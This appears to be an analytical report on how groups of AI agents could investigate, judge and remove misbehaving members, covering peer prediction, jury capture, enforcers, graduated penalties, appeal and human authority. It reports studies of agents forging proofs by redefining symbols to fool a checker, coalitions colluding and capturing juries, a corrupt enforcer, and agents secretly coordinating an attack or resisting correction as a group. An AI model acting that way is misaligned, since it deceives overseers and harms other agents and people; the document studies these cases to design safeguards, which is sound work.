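Impartial selection removes one reason for an agent to lie, but it doesn't give the agent any reason to be careful or honest. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005) to give agents such a reason when nobody can check the truth directly. The mechanism uses each agent's report to predict what another witness will report, and pays the agent more when that prediction is accurate.

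Suppose an agent is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and each of two witnesses independently has an 80% chance of reading the evidence correctly. If one witness sees signs of guilt, there is a 68% chance that the other does too (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A report of "guilty" therefore predicts that the other witness will also report "guilty" with probability 0.68. The witness then earns:

points = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)²)

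Here p is the predicted probability of the report the other witness actually made. A match scores about 90 points and a mismatch about 54. If the other witness is honest, a witness can expect 78 points for reporting honestly and 65 for reporting the opposite of what it saw. This incentive for honesty doesn't require anyone to know whether the accused is guilty.

The reward works only if it outweighs the witness's other interests. If removing a rival is worth 50 points to a witness, losing 13 won't deter a false accusation. The group could increase the reward, but it would also need accurate estimates of how often witnesses are right.

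Witnesses can also earn more points by agreeing to lie. If both always report "guilty", they match every time and earn 90 points each, compared with 78 for honesty. People would normally have to arrange this, but two copies of a model may give the same report by default. If both misread a gap in the log as evidence of guilt, their mistakes match, and they earn more points than two honest witnesses that make independent mistakes. Later versions of the mechanism subtract the agreement expected between reports on unrelated cases. This removes the advantage of always reporting "guilty", but it doesn't solve the problem of copies that misread the same cases in the same way.

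Researchers have applied peer prediction to language models, though not to removal votes. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses it to evaluate and train them. One model, called the expert, predicts the answer of a second model, the target. It makes the prediction both with and without seeing the answer of a third model, the source. The usefulness of the source's answer can then be measured as:

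gain = log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

If seeing the source's answer raises the probability from 40% to 80%, the gain is one bit, using a base-2 logarithm. The expert also sees the source's and target's answers to some earlier questions. If the source and target were copies of each other, the expert could learn from these answers that they usually agree, and the source would earn a high score even when both were wrong.

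### An interest in someone else's removal

An agent that can't influence its own fate may still want a rival removed. In the example with six agents, D and F could both name A because they compete with it, and F's vote would still count whenever the random division put F and A in different halves. The proof of impartiality assumes that F doesn't care what happens to A, which is false whenever members share a budget or compete for credit.

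Removing a voter's personal stake may not make the voter neutral. In Murphy's elimination games, players that had already lost still favoured finalists from their own company.

A group could exclude known rivals as well, but someone would have to identify them. Asking the agents is unreliable, since models are poor at predicting their own behaviour. US federal judges do rule on requests for their own disqualification, which Vermeule explains partly by the burden of bringing in another judge and partly by what the first judge already knows. A group of agents would be safer listing disqualifying relationships in advance and checking records for them. The list might include having filed the accusation, having lost property in the incident, or being due to take over the subject agent's work.

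### Accusing opponents to take away their votes

A faction can abuse exclusion rules to gain a majority. Suppose nine agents decide by simple majority, and four of them form a faction. If an accusation alone suspends an agent's vote, the faction can accuse two of the other five and then win every vote 4–3.

*Art. VIII. Vote*, the chapter on voting in the 1915 edition of the meeting manual *Robert's Rules of Order*, guards against this trick by letting members who are charged together keep their votes. Otherwise, a minority could take over by bringing charges against everyone outside its own faction. The manual adds that "a sense of delicacy" usually stops these members from voting except when their votes might affect the result, so delicacy can't be relied on in close votes. A member charged alone loses the right to vote only after the assembly has ordered a trial, which a minority can't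 do by itself.

A bare majority could still abuse this procedure if removing a member takes more votes than sending it to trial. In a group of nine with a 70% threshold for removal, five agents can't remove anyone. But if five votes are enough to send a member to trial and suspend its voting rights, they can suspend two opponents one after the other, and their five votes are then 71% of the remaining seven. To prevent this, suspending an agent's right to vote on other matters should require as many votes as removing it, or the suspension should apply only to the agent's own case.

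A rule that bars only the accused from voting lets accused allies protect each other. In January 2016, Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, announced that his government would block any EU sanctions against Poland. Poland couldn't vote on its own case, but the decision had to be unanimous, so Hungary's vote was enough to protect it. In *Can Poland be Sanctioned by the EU?* (Verfassungsblog, 2016), the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele proposed opening proceedings against both countries so that neither could veto sanctions on the other.

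Several readers replied that Article 354 excludes only the state whose case is being decided. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2020) also notes that the treaties have no rule on other states facing the same procedure. The EU opened proceedings against Poland in 2017 and Hungary in 2018, but neither state lost its voting rights. Members of the European Parliament were on track to end the case against Hungary in September 2026, according to Euronews' *MEPs on track to end article 7 'nuclear option' against Hungary* (2026).

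Scheppele's proposal would require four-fifths of the Council to agree before a state received a formal warning, a safeguard that a simple accusation lacks. But that majority would still have a reason to warn a state to keep it from voting in another case. Groups of agents often have better records than governments, so they could require an independent check of the logs to show that a co-accused agent took part in the same conduct before excluding it. The accuser should also lose its vote in the case, so that charging an opponent removes a vote from both sides.

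### The lack of tests on AI agents

No published experiment appears to have tested recusal rules or impartial selection on language-model agents that vote on removing one another. Ye and Steinhardt's software discarded reports that agents filed against themselves, but they didn't compare it with a version that accepted such reports. Researchers could test recusal fairly easily in existing simulations by running the same misconduct case with everyone voting, with only the accused agent excluded, and with the accuser and known rivals excluded too. They could compare how often each group removed innocent agents and kept guilty ones.

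A separate test could ask agents to name one peer for removal, either under ordinary counting or under random division. Agents that vote strategically to protect themselves should choose differently once they learn that their ballots can't affect their own chances of removal. They might not, though, because a language model may not understand or act on a mathematical proof that lying doesn't help.

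## Juries and appointed enforcers

A group can hand each decision to a jury chosen for that case, or to a few permanent enforcers, instead of having every eligible member vote. Only the jurors or enforcers then have to read the evidence, and the other agents can keep working. But a coalition that wants to control the result has fewer agents to win over.

### Google DeepMind's test of juries

Google DeepMind tested juries in *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, which it posted on 4 December 2026. According to EconoTimes, 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures written for the proof checker Lean 4. Most of the agents ran on two Gemini 4 models, Hydrogen and Argon. The researchers ran more than 200 simulations under 37 conditions.

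DeepMind's September study had the same numbers of agents and conjectures, but Clark notes that its agents lacked the tools to stop the cheats. In the new study, some groups could retract a proof, and juries could sanction the agent behind it, with penalties up to expulsion.

Without these powers, fraudulent proofs made up 44% to 50% of all proofs, close to the 48% in the September study. With the powers, the groups retracted every fraudulent proof, expelled every offender and sanctioned no honest agents, although nobody had specifically told the agents to monitor one another.

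EconoTimes reports only the combined effect of these powers, and retraction may account for much of it. The cheating in September had spread through the shared library, so deleting fake proofs might have stopped it even if the cheats had stayed. Testing a group that could retract proofs but not expel members would show whether expulsion was necessary.

The perfect record also comes from few runs per condition, between five and six on average if the total was only slightly above 200. With no wrongful sanctions in five runs, the true rate could still be as high as 45% of runs, at the 95% confidence level. Fifty such runs would lower that limit to about 6%.

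A dishonest coalition of about half the agents could take over juries of peers and use them to expel honest members. Independent juries and juries of designated "police" agents were harder to take over. EconoTimes doesn't report how large the juries were, how the group chose them or how much better the alternatives did.

### The odds of capturing a jury

Suppose a group draws its jurors at random, a simple majority decides, and members of a coalition always vote together. On a jury of five, the coalition needs three seats. If its share of the group is s, the chance that it gets them is:

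P(capture) = 10 × s³ × (1 − s)² + 5 × s⁴ × (1 − s) + s⁵

The three terms are the chances of winning exactly three, four and five seats. For a coalition of 30%, these are 13.2%, 2.8% and 0.2%, which add up to about 16%.

| Coalition's share of the group | Jury of 5 | Jury of 11 | Jury of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.8% | 1.2% | 0.04% |
| 30% | 16.3% | 7.8% | 1.7% |
| 40% | 31.7% | 24.7% | 15.4% |
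| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68.3% | 75.3% | 84.6% |

The table treats each seat as a separate draw from a very large group. In a group of exactly 100, each coalition member drawn leaves fewer for the remaining seats, so a coalition of 30 would capture 15.8% of five-member juries and 6.6% of eleven-member ones.

Larger juries protect a group against a minority coalition but help a majority one. If the coalition is exactly half the group, jury size makes no difference as long as the number of jurors is odd. If DeepMind's peer juries were random draws, such a coalition would have won half its cases by luck. A coalition with 40% of the group would still hold a majority on almost a third of five-member juries.

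A coalition can also keep bringing cases. If it makes up 30% of the group and each case gets a new five-member jury, it has a 51% chance of capturing at least one jury in four cases and an 83% chance in ten. With eleven-member juries, the chance over ten cases falls to 56%. A rule against trying the same agent twice wouldn't help much, because the coalition could accuse someone else. Penalising failed accusations, as Ye and Steinhardt's reputation rules do, would help more.

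Each case a coalition wins makes its next one easier. A coalition of 30 in a group of 100 becomes half the group once it has expelled 40 honest members. Honest members can expel the coalition's members too, so the outcome may depend on which side brings more cases. If the two sides start equal, each wins half its cases at first, and whichever gets ahead then has better odds.

The group could require four votes out of five to convict. That would cut a 30% coalition's chance of convicting an innocent agent from 16% to 3%. But two jurors could then block a conviction, and the coalition would have at least two seats on 47% of juries, so its own members would often escape.

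### Why independent and police juries do better

When a group draws jurors from its own members, a larger coalition gets more seats. Independent juries may have done better because their members came from outside the group, so a coalition couldn't gain seats by recruiting more agents. An outside juror could still run on the same model as the coalition's members and share their blind spots, but it wouldn't be following their plan.

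A permanent body of enforcers makes a coalition less likely to control any cases, but increases the number it controls if it gets a majority. Suppose the group with a 30% coalition draws five enforcers at random and keeps them for ten cases. The coalition has a 16% chance of getting a majority, which would give it control of all ten cases. With ten separate juries, it has an 83% chance of controlling at least one case. On average, it controls 1.6 cases out of ten under either system.

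The average is therefore no reason to prefer permanent enforcers, and a group whose enforcers were captured might never recover. The advantage of permanent enforcers is that a group can examine five candidates closely before they start, which would be impractical for every juror in every case. Even imperfect screening that halves the coalition's share of the candidates from 30% to 15% would cut the chance of capture from 16% to under 3%.

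### Giving one agent the job

A jury can decide only the cases that someone brings to it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues tested whether agents in teams look for problems and act on them. The agents were asked to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both with this data, so the researchers measured how many sepsis cases the agents' programs caught.

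A single agent was usually more careful than a team of nine running on the same model, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases the program caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6. Teams running on Mythos Preview tested the finished program less often than single agents did, found harmful results less often, and were less likely to try to fix what they found. This is diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves to others a problem it would have dealt with alone.

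Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably close the gap. Neither did having coders review one another's work or requiring them to refer concerns to the manager. Having the manager name one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any file, worked better, although results were uneven with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

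Across the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 26 percentage points higher with a safety lead than with an ordinary team. About three-quarters of that gain disappeared when Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. The lead therefore seems to have helped mainly by making sure that some agent checked for harm and tried to fix it. The written specification by itself added 15 points. Almost none of that gain came from those three behaviours, so the specification probably made the agents more cautious in general.

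This explanation has some weaknesses. The model that labelled the agents' behaviour had access to the outcome of each run, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. The link was also weaker in a second task, in which agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. In that task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

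DeepMind's agents caught every fraud without anyone assigning them the job. This may be because the fake proofs in the September study took problems away from honest agents, whereas a missed case of sepsis harms a patient outside the team. A group may therefore need a named investigator most when its members' misconduct hurts outsiders.

The sepsis experiment doesn't show that a group should let one agent expel others, because the safety lead repaired work and punished nobody, and the teams contained no dishonest agents. In a group with a hostile coalition, the coalition would have reason to take over the lead's position first.

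### Who appoints the enforcers

The project manager in the sepsis experiment chose the safety lead from the coders, so the lead could end up checking its own code. Srinivasan and colleagues gave the enforcer more independence when they had teams write consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. An "ethics lead" outside the normal chain of command had authority over the whole team. With Opus 4.1, teams with an ethics lead wrote proposals that scored higher on ethics than a single agent's. The researchers didn't compare an inside and an outside lead on the same task, so it's unclear how much the independence contributed.

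A group could elect its enforcers instead of drawing them at random. If each seat goes to the candidate with a majority, a united coalition with 51% of the votes can fill every seat, while one with 30% gets none if the other members agree on candidates. In a random draw of five, the 51% coalition gets a majority of the seats 52% of the time, and the 30% coalition does so 16% of the time. Elections are therefore safer against a small coalition but much more dangerous against a large one. A group usually won't know how large a hidden coalition is, so a lottery is the more cautious choice.

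The people running the system could also appoint the enforcers, or approve a pool of candidates from which the group draws at random. A coalition couldn't then gain control by recruiting more members. But the arrangement would depend on the judgement of whoever approved the pool, and if the pool were all copies of one model, a single flaw could compromise every enforcer.

### Who watches the enforcers

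A dishonest enforcer can make its own record look good. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society in which agents belong to several organisations. In one condition, the central host that enforces the rules cheats. By design, one organisation's crimes go ahead and the host never finds them proven. The design also lets the host uphold false reports, which shouldn't happen in any other condition.

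The experiment tests whether victims report a smaller share of the crimes they suffer, because earlier reports led nowhere, and whether they try to strike back. Either response could help a corrupt enforcer, because a fall in reports looks like a fall in crime and retaliation gives the enforcer real offences to punish. To detect underreporting, an auditor would need to compare reports with the crimes in the logs, as this study does, instead of just counting reports.

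Publishing everything the enforcers do can make misconduct worse. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026) reports that full disclosure of monitoring and punishment increased corruption when adversaries attacked a group of cooperating agents. Disclosure let agents see that others were misbehaving and that oversight was failing. This fits Chen's finding that agents copy whatever conduct they have seen in their group.

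The researchers haven't yet separated the effect of seeing peers misbehave from the effect of seeing the enforcers' decisions. If seeing misbehaviour causes most of the harm, a group could safely publish verdicts and reasons while keeping details of undetected or unpunished offences from its members. An outside auditor could still read the full record. Members need at least the verdicts and reasons, because they can't follow a rule or challenge its misuse without knowing how the enforcers apply it.

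An auditor could also test enforcers by bringing a false charge against an agent whose log shows it did nothing wrong. Honest enforcers should dismiss the charge. The auditor would have to choose the accused carefully, because enforcers controlled by a coalition might convict only the coalition's rivals. Enforcers that recognised the test could behave well until it was over.

### Cases that software can't check

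The capture calculations depend on honest jurors always reaching the right verdict. That assumption is reasonable for a fraudulent proof. In the September study, as The Next Web explains, an agent could redefine a theorem's symbols to make an unproven conjecture trivially true without changing the theorem's text. The automatic checker missed this, but a juror that reads the whole file can see the redefinition. A juror has much less evidence to judge by if an agent deleted a colleague's work and says it was following an unclear order.

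Suppose honest jurors judge such cases correctly only 70% of the time and make mistakes independently. Even without a coalition, a jury of five would convict an innocent agent 16% of the time. This is the same figure as for a 30% coalition among perfect jurors, because in both cases each seat has a 30% chance of producing a wrong vote. If the group also has a 30% coalition that wants a conviction, the chance of a wrong vote in each seat becomes:

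0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51

The jury would then convict an innocent agent 52% of the time, and a larger jury would do no better. When the evidence is this hard to judge, a coalition of 30% is as dangerous as a coalition of 50% would be if honest jurors never made mistakes.

Academic peer review gives some idea of how AI panels handle questions that no program can settle. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes a study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues, who had eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to machine-learning conferences. The panel agreed with human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would, but its eight reviews together missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had found. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ones, so discussion might make jurors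 more confident without making them more accurate.

Wei and colleagues also asked nine models to decide whether to accept each paper. All nine disagreed with the conference on 11.2% of papers when they read AI-written reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. All nine recommended accepting one rejected paper after reading the AI-written reviews, but most agreed with the rejection after reading the human ones.

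Part of that difference is unsurprising, because the conferences presumably based their decisions on the same human reviews. Those decisions could also be wrong. Even so, the experiment suggests that an independent jury can be unanimously wrong if the agents that prepare its evidence have missed something. A group that chooses its jurors carefully should be equally careful about who writes the case file, and should also give jurors the original logs.

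A jury of agents could still settle part of a disputed case. DeepMind's juries made no errors on questions similar to whether an agent deleted a file, though the agent's reasons are harder to judge. If the jury voted separately on the facts and the penalty, a reviewer could also accept the factual findings and overturn the penalty.

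## Graduated penalties, appeal and human authority

After a guilty verdict, a group still has to choose a penalty, tell the agent about it and correct any mistake. Several proposals from 2026 cover these steps, but researchers have tested only parts of them.

### Sealed votes in Deliberative Curation

Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, sets out a protocol for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. The agents vote on entries, not on members, but the protocol also has penalties for members that misbehave. A new entry can go through four stages:

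1. **Fast track.** The software accepts the entry if no established agent objects within a set time, such as three hours.
2. **Formal vote.** If an agent objects, reviewers can discuss the entry for a limited time. They then vote for, against or neutral, and give a reason from a fixed list. Votes count for more if the voter has a good record.
3. **Arbitration.** If the vote is inconclusive, an arbiter checks whether the discussion was fair and whether anyone manipulated it, then makes a binding decision.
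4. **Human review.** If an agent contests that decision, the software freezes the entry until a human administrator has looked at it.

A group that adapts this protocol to removals should leave out the fast track. Otherwise, an agent could be removed just because nobody noticed the proposal in time.

Reviewers can't see one another's votes until voting closes. Commit-reveal voting can ensure this. Each voter combines its vote with a secret random number and publishes a code computed from the two. Nobody can work out the vote from the code, and if the voter changes its vote, the code no longer matches. Once every voter has published a code, they all reveal their votes and numbers, which anyone can check against the codes. Alternatively, a trusted program could hold the votes until the deadline.

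Johnson tested the protocol on 100 simulated agents, which were simple programs with fixed behaviour, not language models. Some judged honestly, some manipulated votes, and a tenth copied the voter with the highest reputation. The table shows the share of accepted entries that were good, averaged over 30 runs.

| Version | 40% of agents honest | 25% of agents honest |
|---|---|---|
| Full protocol | 82.6% | 80.7% |
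| Votes visible during voting | 74.4% | 72.1% |
| All votes count equally | 79.4% | 73.8% |
| No discussion | 82.5% | 80.3% |
| No sanctions | 82.6% | 80.7% |
| Simple majority vote | 79.1% | 74.0% |

Sealing the votes improved the result by 8.2 and 8.6 percentage points, more than any other feature. However, the size of the gain depends on how many agents Johnson programmed to copy others. Language models tend to follow a majority, but this simulation can't show how much sealed votes would help them. Sealing also can't undo the influence of earlier discussion, so Johnson suggests reviewers could form their own assessments before they see anyone else's arguments.

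Two features of the protocol would need to change for removal votes. Agents lose reputation when they vote against the final decision, so an agent could lose influence for defending an innocent colleague. Johnson proposes rewarding dissenters who later turn out to be right, but that helps only if someone discovers the mistake. Commit-reveal voting also eventually makes every vote public, which exposes voters to retaliation. In one set of ten simulations in *Guardrails Between Agents*, offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them. Johnson mentions an alternative in which each agent can check that its vote was counted but nobody can see how others voted.

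Johnson's penalties escalate from warnings to limits on activity, suspended privileges and finally a ban. No simulated agent broke enough rules to receive even the lowest penalty, so switching the sanctions off changed nothing. Johnson acknowledges that the simulation provides no direct evidence that the sanctions are necessary or effective. Confusingly, the paper also reports that 3.3% to 6.8% of honest or malfunctioning agents wrongly received serious sanctions. It gives the same figures for the version without sanctions, so they can't describe penalties that were actually imposed.

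### Separate powers in AgentCity

In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose a system for agents that have different owners and work together over the internet. Agents make the rules for their joint work, software carries them out, and humans judge disputes. The rules are smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a public blockchain where anyone can read them. Agents pass them in ranked votes with a quorum of 60%, but only humans can change the constitution or the standards for evaluating agents.

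If an agent's behaviour departs sharply from its usual pattern, the software freezes its work and refers the case to a panel of at least five people. The panel can lift the freeze or order a sanction. Nobody associated with a participating agent can serve on it, and no member can be the sole approver of more than two decisions of the same type in a row. Penalties fall on the agent's owner, who pays a deposit when registering the agent and can lose some of it.

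Very little of this is supported by evidence. Ruan and Zhang showed that their experiment was feasible in a pilot with five agents and mock contracts. Their April 2026 text describes the main experiment, with 200 agents, as still in progress. They plan to remove 20 of the most reputable agents halfway through each run and add 15 hostile ones, including a voting bloc of five. The experiment won't test human judgement, because a program with fixed rules will stand in for the panel. They also assume that the agents running the system are honest, including the one that prepares evidence for the other agents' debates.

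### Why penalties rise in steps

The idea of graduated sanctions comes largely from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that share fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight principles behind the arrangements that lasted. One was that penalties should be small for minor or first offences and larger for serious or repeated ones. A small penalty reminds members of the rules without driving away someone who made a mistake or broke a rule in an emergency. The other principles include monitoring, accessible ways to resolve conflicts, and a say for members in making the rules.

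Graduated penalties also reduce the harm from mistaken verdicts. Suppose each hearing has a 5% chance of convicting an innocent agent. If a group removes agents after three convictions instead of one, an innocent agent that faces three hearings has a one in 8,000 chance of removal (0.05³). This assumes the mistakes are independent, but three hearings that rely on the same faulty log offer little more protection than one. A guilty agent also gets two more chances to do damage, so a serious offence should skip the lower penalties.

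In an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, agents actually received graduated penalties. Two agents ran competing firms that sold the same two products. Such firms can collude by taking one product each, even if they never communicate. A program watched the market and responded in steps:

- A warning cost nothing.
- A fine took 35%, 75% or all of a firm's profit for the round.
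- A suspension stopped production for a fixed period, such as five rounds.

Firms could earn lighter fines through good conduct, and every penalty had a route back to good standing.

Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the 90 runs without rules, 44% of the runs with only a written ban in the prompt, and 5.6% of the runs with the penalties. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It also refused 244 requests for suspension because the firms had not colluded for long enough.

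This is good evidence that penalties can work where instructions fail. It is weaker evidence for graduating them, because the main comparison had no version with a single fixed penalty. The program triggered penalties using much the same market measures that the researchers used to score collusion, so firms might have learned to stay below the limits and collude in ways that neither set of measures captured. Warnings that carry no penalty and expire are another possible loophole, since an agent could break a rule, wait and break it again. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list such cycles among the weaknesses that need testing.

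They also give a condition for deterrence:

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty ≥ gain from breaking the rule

*Guardrails Between Agents* describes a simulated town, a remake of Emergence World in which every agent ran on Grok, where the expected penalty for a crime was smaller than the gain. By the researchers' rough calculation, a typical crime earned 80 points of Influence, and the penalty for a proven report was 210. Agents reported only about a third of crimes, so even if every report were proven, the expected penalty was about 69 points. Removing the profit would have required either a reporting rate of at least 38% or a penalty of about 242 points.

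After 49 of the 57 sanctions in those ten runs, the same agent committed another crime, typically within one simulated hour. One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57. Its profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict. Higher penalties might not have deterred Anchor at all, whereas fines in the market experiment reduced the profit that the firms were trying to maximise.

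When an agent doesn't respond to penalties, the group can take away its means of doing harm. In eight other runs of the simulated town, the software blocked every attempt to use the tools for violence, theft and arson. Anchor made 109 of the 124 attempts, and no crimes occurred. The researchers designed the protocol they were testing, but the result is to be expected because the agents couldn't commit these crimes without the tools. A sensible series of penalties would therefore include the loss of specific tools before suspension.

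### Notice and appeal for an agent without memory

An accused person can normally expect to learn the charge, see the evidence, reply and appeal. These rights are harder to give an agent that keeps no memory between sessions, because it may not know that it has been penalized or remember what it did to deserve it. A rule requiring these steps could still affect the vote, since Rehm's agents approved fewer removals when their prompt required due process.

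Johnson would have the software enforce penalties whether or not the agent knows about them, and let agents and their operators look up their status. Johnson adds that ignorance of a sanction is no defence. That is fair to operators, who can keep records, but an agent that has forgotten its sanction has no reason to look it up. In the market experiment, the software instead put each firm's status in the agents' prompts every round, with advice on how to recover. A notice of removal should also go to the operator, because a suspended agent may never run again to read it.

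The group should save the agent's instructions, messages and tool logs as soon as someone accuses it. A later session can then read them and reply on the agent's behalf. It may be a fairer judge than the original session, since the models tested by Khullar and colleagues judged their own actions less leniently in a new conversation. But the later session has no memory of why the agent acted and may invent a plausible motive, so the group should treat its explanation as an argument about the saved evidence, not as further evidence.

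*Governance by Design* (2026) proposes a judicial body for agent societies that would hear appeals and keep a register of precedents, because wrongly sanctioned agents otherwise have no recourse. Johnson's rules for challenging an accepted entry offer a partial model. A new panel hears the challenge without any of the original reviewers, more reviewers must take part, and retracting an entry takes a larger majority than accepting one. For removals, requiring a larger majority would make mistakes harder to correct, because a wrongly removed agent would need more support to return than was needed to remove it. A better rule would end the removal unless the new panel supports it by the original threshold.

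An appeal also needs a record that the first judge doesn't control. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, a dishonest host that kept the only log upheld all 55 false reports against innocent agents and none of the 42 genuine complaints. An appeal to the same host would have been pointless. When every organisation kept and checked its own copy of the record, none of those 55 false reports succeeded.

The victims in that study kept reporting, and complaints from the honest organisations rose from three on the first day to 24 on the second, with no increase in retaliation. But no agent proposed removing a member of the host's organisation. A group therefore can't count on its members to correct a corrupt judge, and every permanent removal should get an independent review even if nobody asks for one.

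### Suspension and deletion

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of exclusion. An agent can stay in the system but lose access to its most valuable dealings, be suspended for a fixed time, or be removed permanently. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a version of the mildest kind, in which other agents restrict their dealings with an offender in proportion to a verified breach and restore them once it has made amends.

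Johnson also separates punishment from quarantine, which is for agents that malfunction. Random errors suggest a fault, while errors that consistently favour one side suggest bad intent. A quarantined agent has less influence but doesn't advance to harsher penalties, and it can return once its operator repairs it. If nobody repairs it in time, the ordinary penalties apply. Johnson didn't test separately whether this distinction prevents wrongful sanctions.

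A mistaken suspension can be fully undone only if the agent can resume with its memory, role and resources intact. In Emergence World, an agent that couldn't recharge while suspended might run out of energy and die before its appeal, even though nobody had voted to delete it. The group would therefore have to pause the agent's energy loss during the suspension.

Restoring an agent's memory may also restore its bad habits. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports that agents that had learned to collude for a reward kept colluding after the reward stopped. The collusion also persisted in the remaining agent when its partner was replaced. If the reward was still available, the remaining agent drew newcomers into colluding, even when they ran on other models. Wiping the agents' memory ended the collusion, but a partial wipe often didn't.

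Deleting one offender may achieve little if other agents remember the scheme or still benefit from it. A group may have to change the incentive, or erase the memories of members that nobody has accused. It should archive those memories first, because they may contain evidence that would clear an innocent agent.

Deletion is also easy to evade. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer can make a tiny change to a banned model and bring it back under a new name. AgentCity's deposit deals with this better than a ban on the agent, because the owner loses money whatever the replacement is called.

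The best argument for deletion is that someone might restart a dangerous agent without permission. A group can reduce that risk by giving the stored copy to someone outside the group. This also keeps an appeal possible, so it is usually better than deletion.

### Who has the final say

Agents could make the decisions themselves, with humans auditing those decisions afterward. The main advantage is speed. In DeepMind's September study, the cheating was over long before the researchers read the complaints. Agents may also be more willing to follow rules they made themselves. Ruan and Zhang cite Ostrom's finding that people comply more with rules they choose than with identical rules imposed on them, though agents may not behave the same way. An audit can reverse a fine or a short suspension, but it can't restore an agent whose memory no longer exists.

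Under another arrangement, agents recommend a penalty and humans decide. A named person then has to justify the decision and can be held accountable for it. But people who receive too many cases may approve the recommendations without reading them. Graduated penalties reduce this risk because few cases reach the most severe level. In the market experiment, only 12 of the 742 penalties were suspensions. A person who reviewed every request for suspension, including the 244 that the program refused, would have had about three cases per run.

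Humans could also keep sole power to remove agents, which makes most sense when the whole group may be compromised. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation secretly coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson writes that there is no evidence any of the agents tried to report or stop the others. The agents that joined in were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so more honest agents might have objected. But Anderson also cites research showing that agents can accept human correction individually and still resist it as a group.

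The UK AI Security Institute reported a similar case in August, in which agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. *Guardrails Between Agents* notes that the maintainer's refusal exposed the agents' conduct. Both evaluations show why a group's own vote shouldn't be the only way to stop one of its members. Because both had deliberately relaxed some safeguards, they don't measure how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use.

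The operator's legal responsibility is another reason for human control. Johnson cites the European Union's AI Act for the principle that whoever deploys an AI system is responsible for its behaviour, however autonomous it is. The Act also requires that people be able to oversee and interrupt high-risk systems, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. An operator who is liable for an agent's conduct needs to be able to withdraw that agent at any time, whatever the group decides.

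Humans can have conflicts of interest too. An operator may want to protect its own agent or get rid of a competitor's, and the dishonest host in *Guardrails Between Agents* represented such an operator. AgentCity's rule against judges connected to a participating agent would therefore be useful in any system where humans decide.

Who should decide probably depends on the penalty. Agents could issue warnings and short suspensions, which are easy to reverse, while independent humans decide on permanent exclusion. Deletion should need the operator's agreement as well, since excluding an agent from a group doesn't require destroying it. Humans should also be able to suspend an agent that the group has voted to keep. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) gives a human-governed body similar power to override a consensus among agents.

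This arrangement needs a rule for when no human responds. A suspension over a minor charge could end automatically after a day, while one over a serious threat could continue until a person reviews it. While agents are suspended, the group should postpone any vote they could have swung, so that a coalition cannot win a vote by suspending its opponents.
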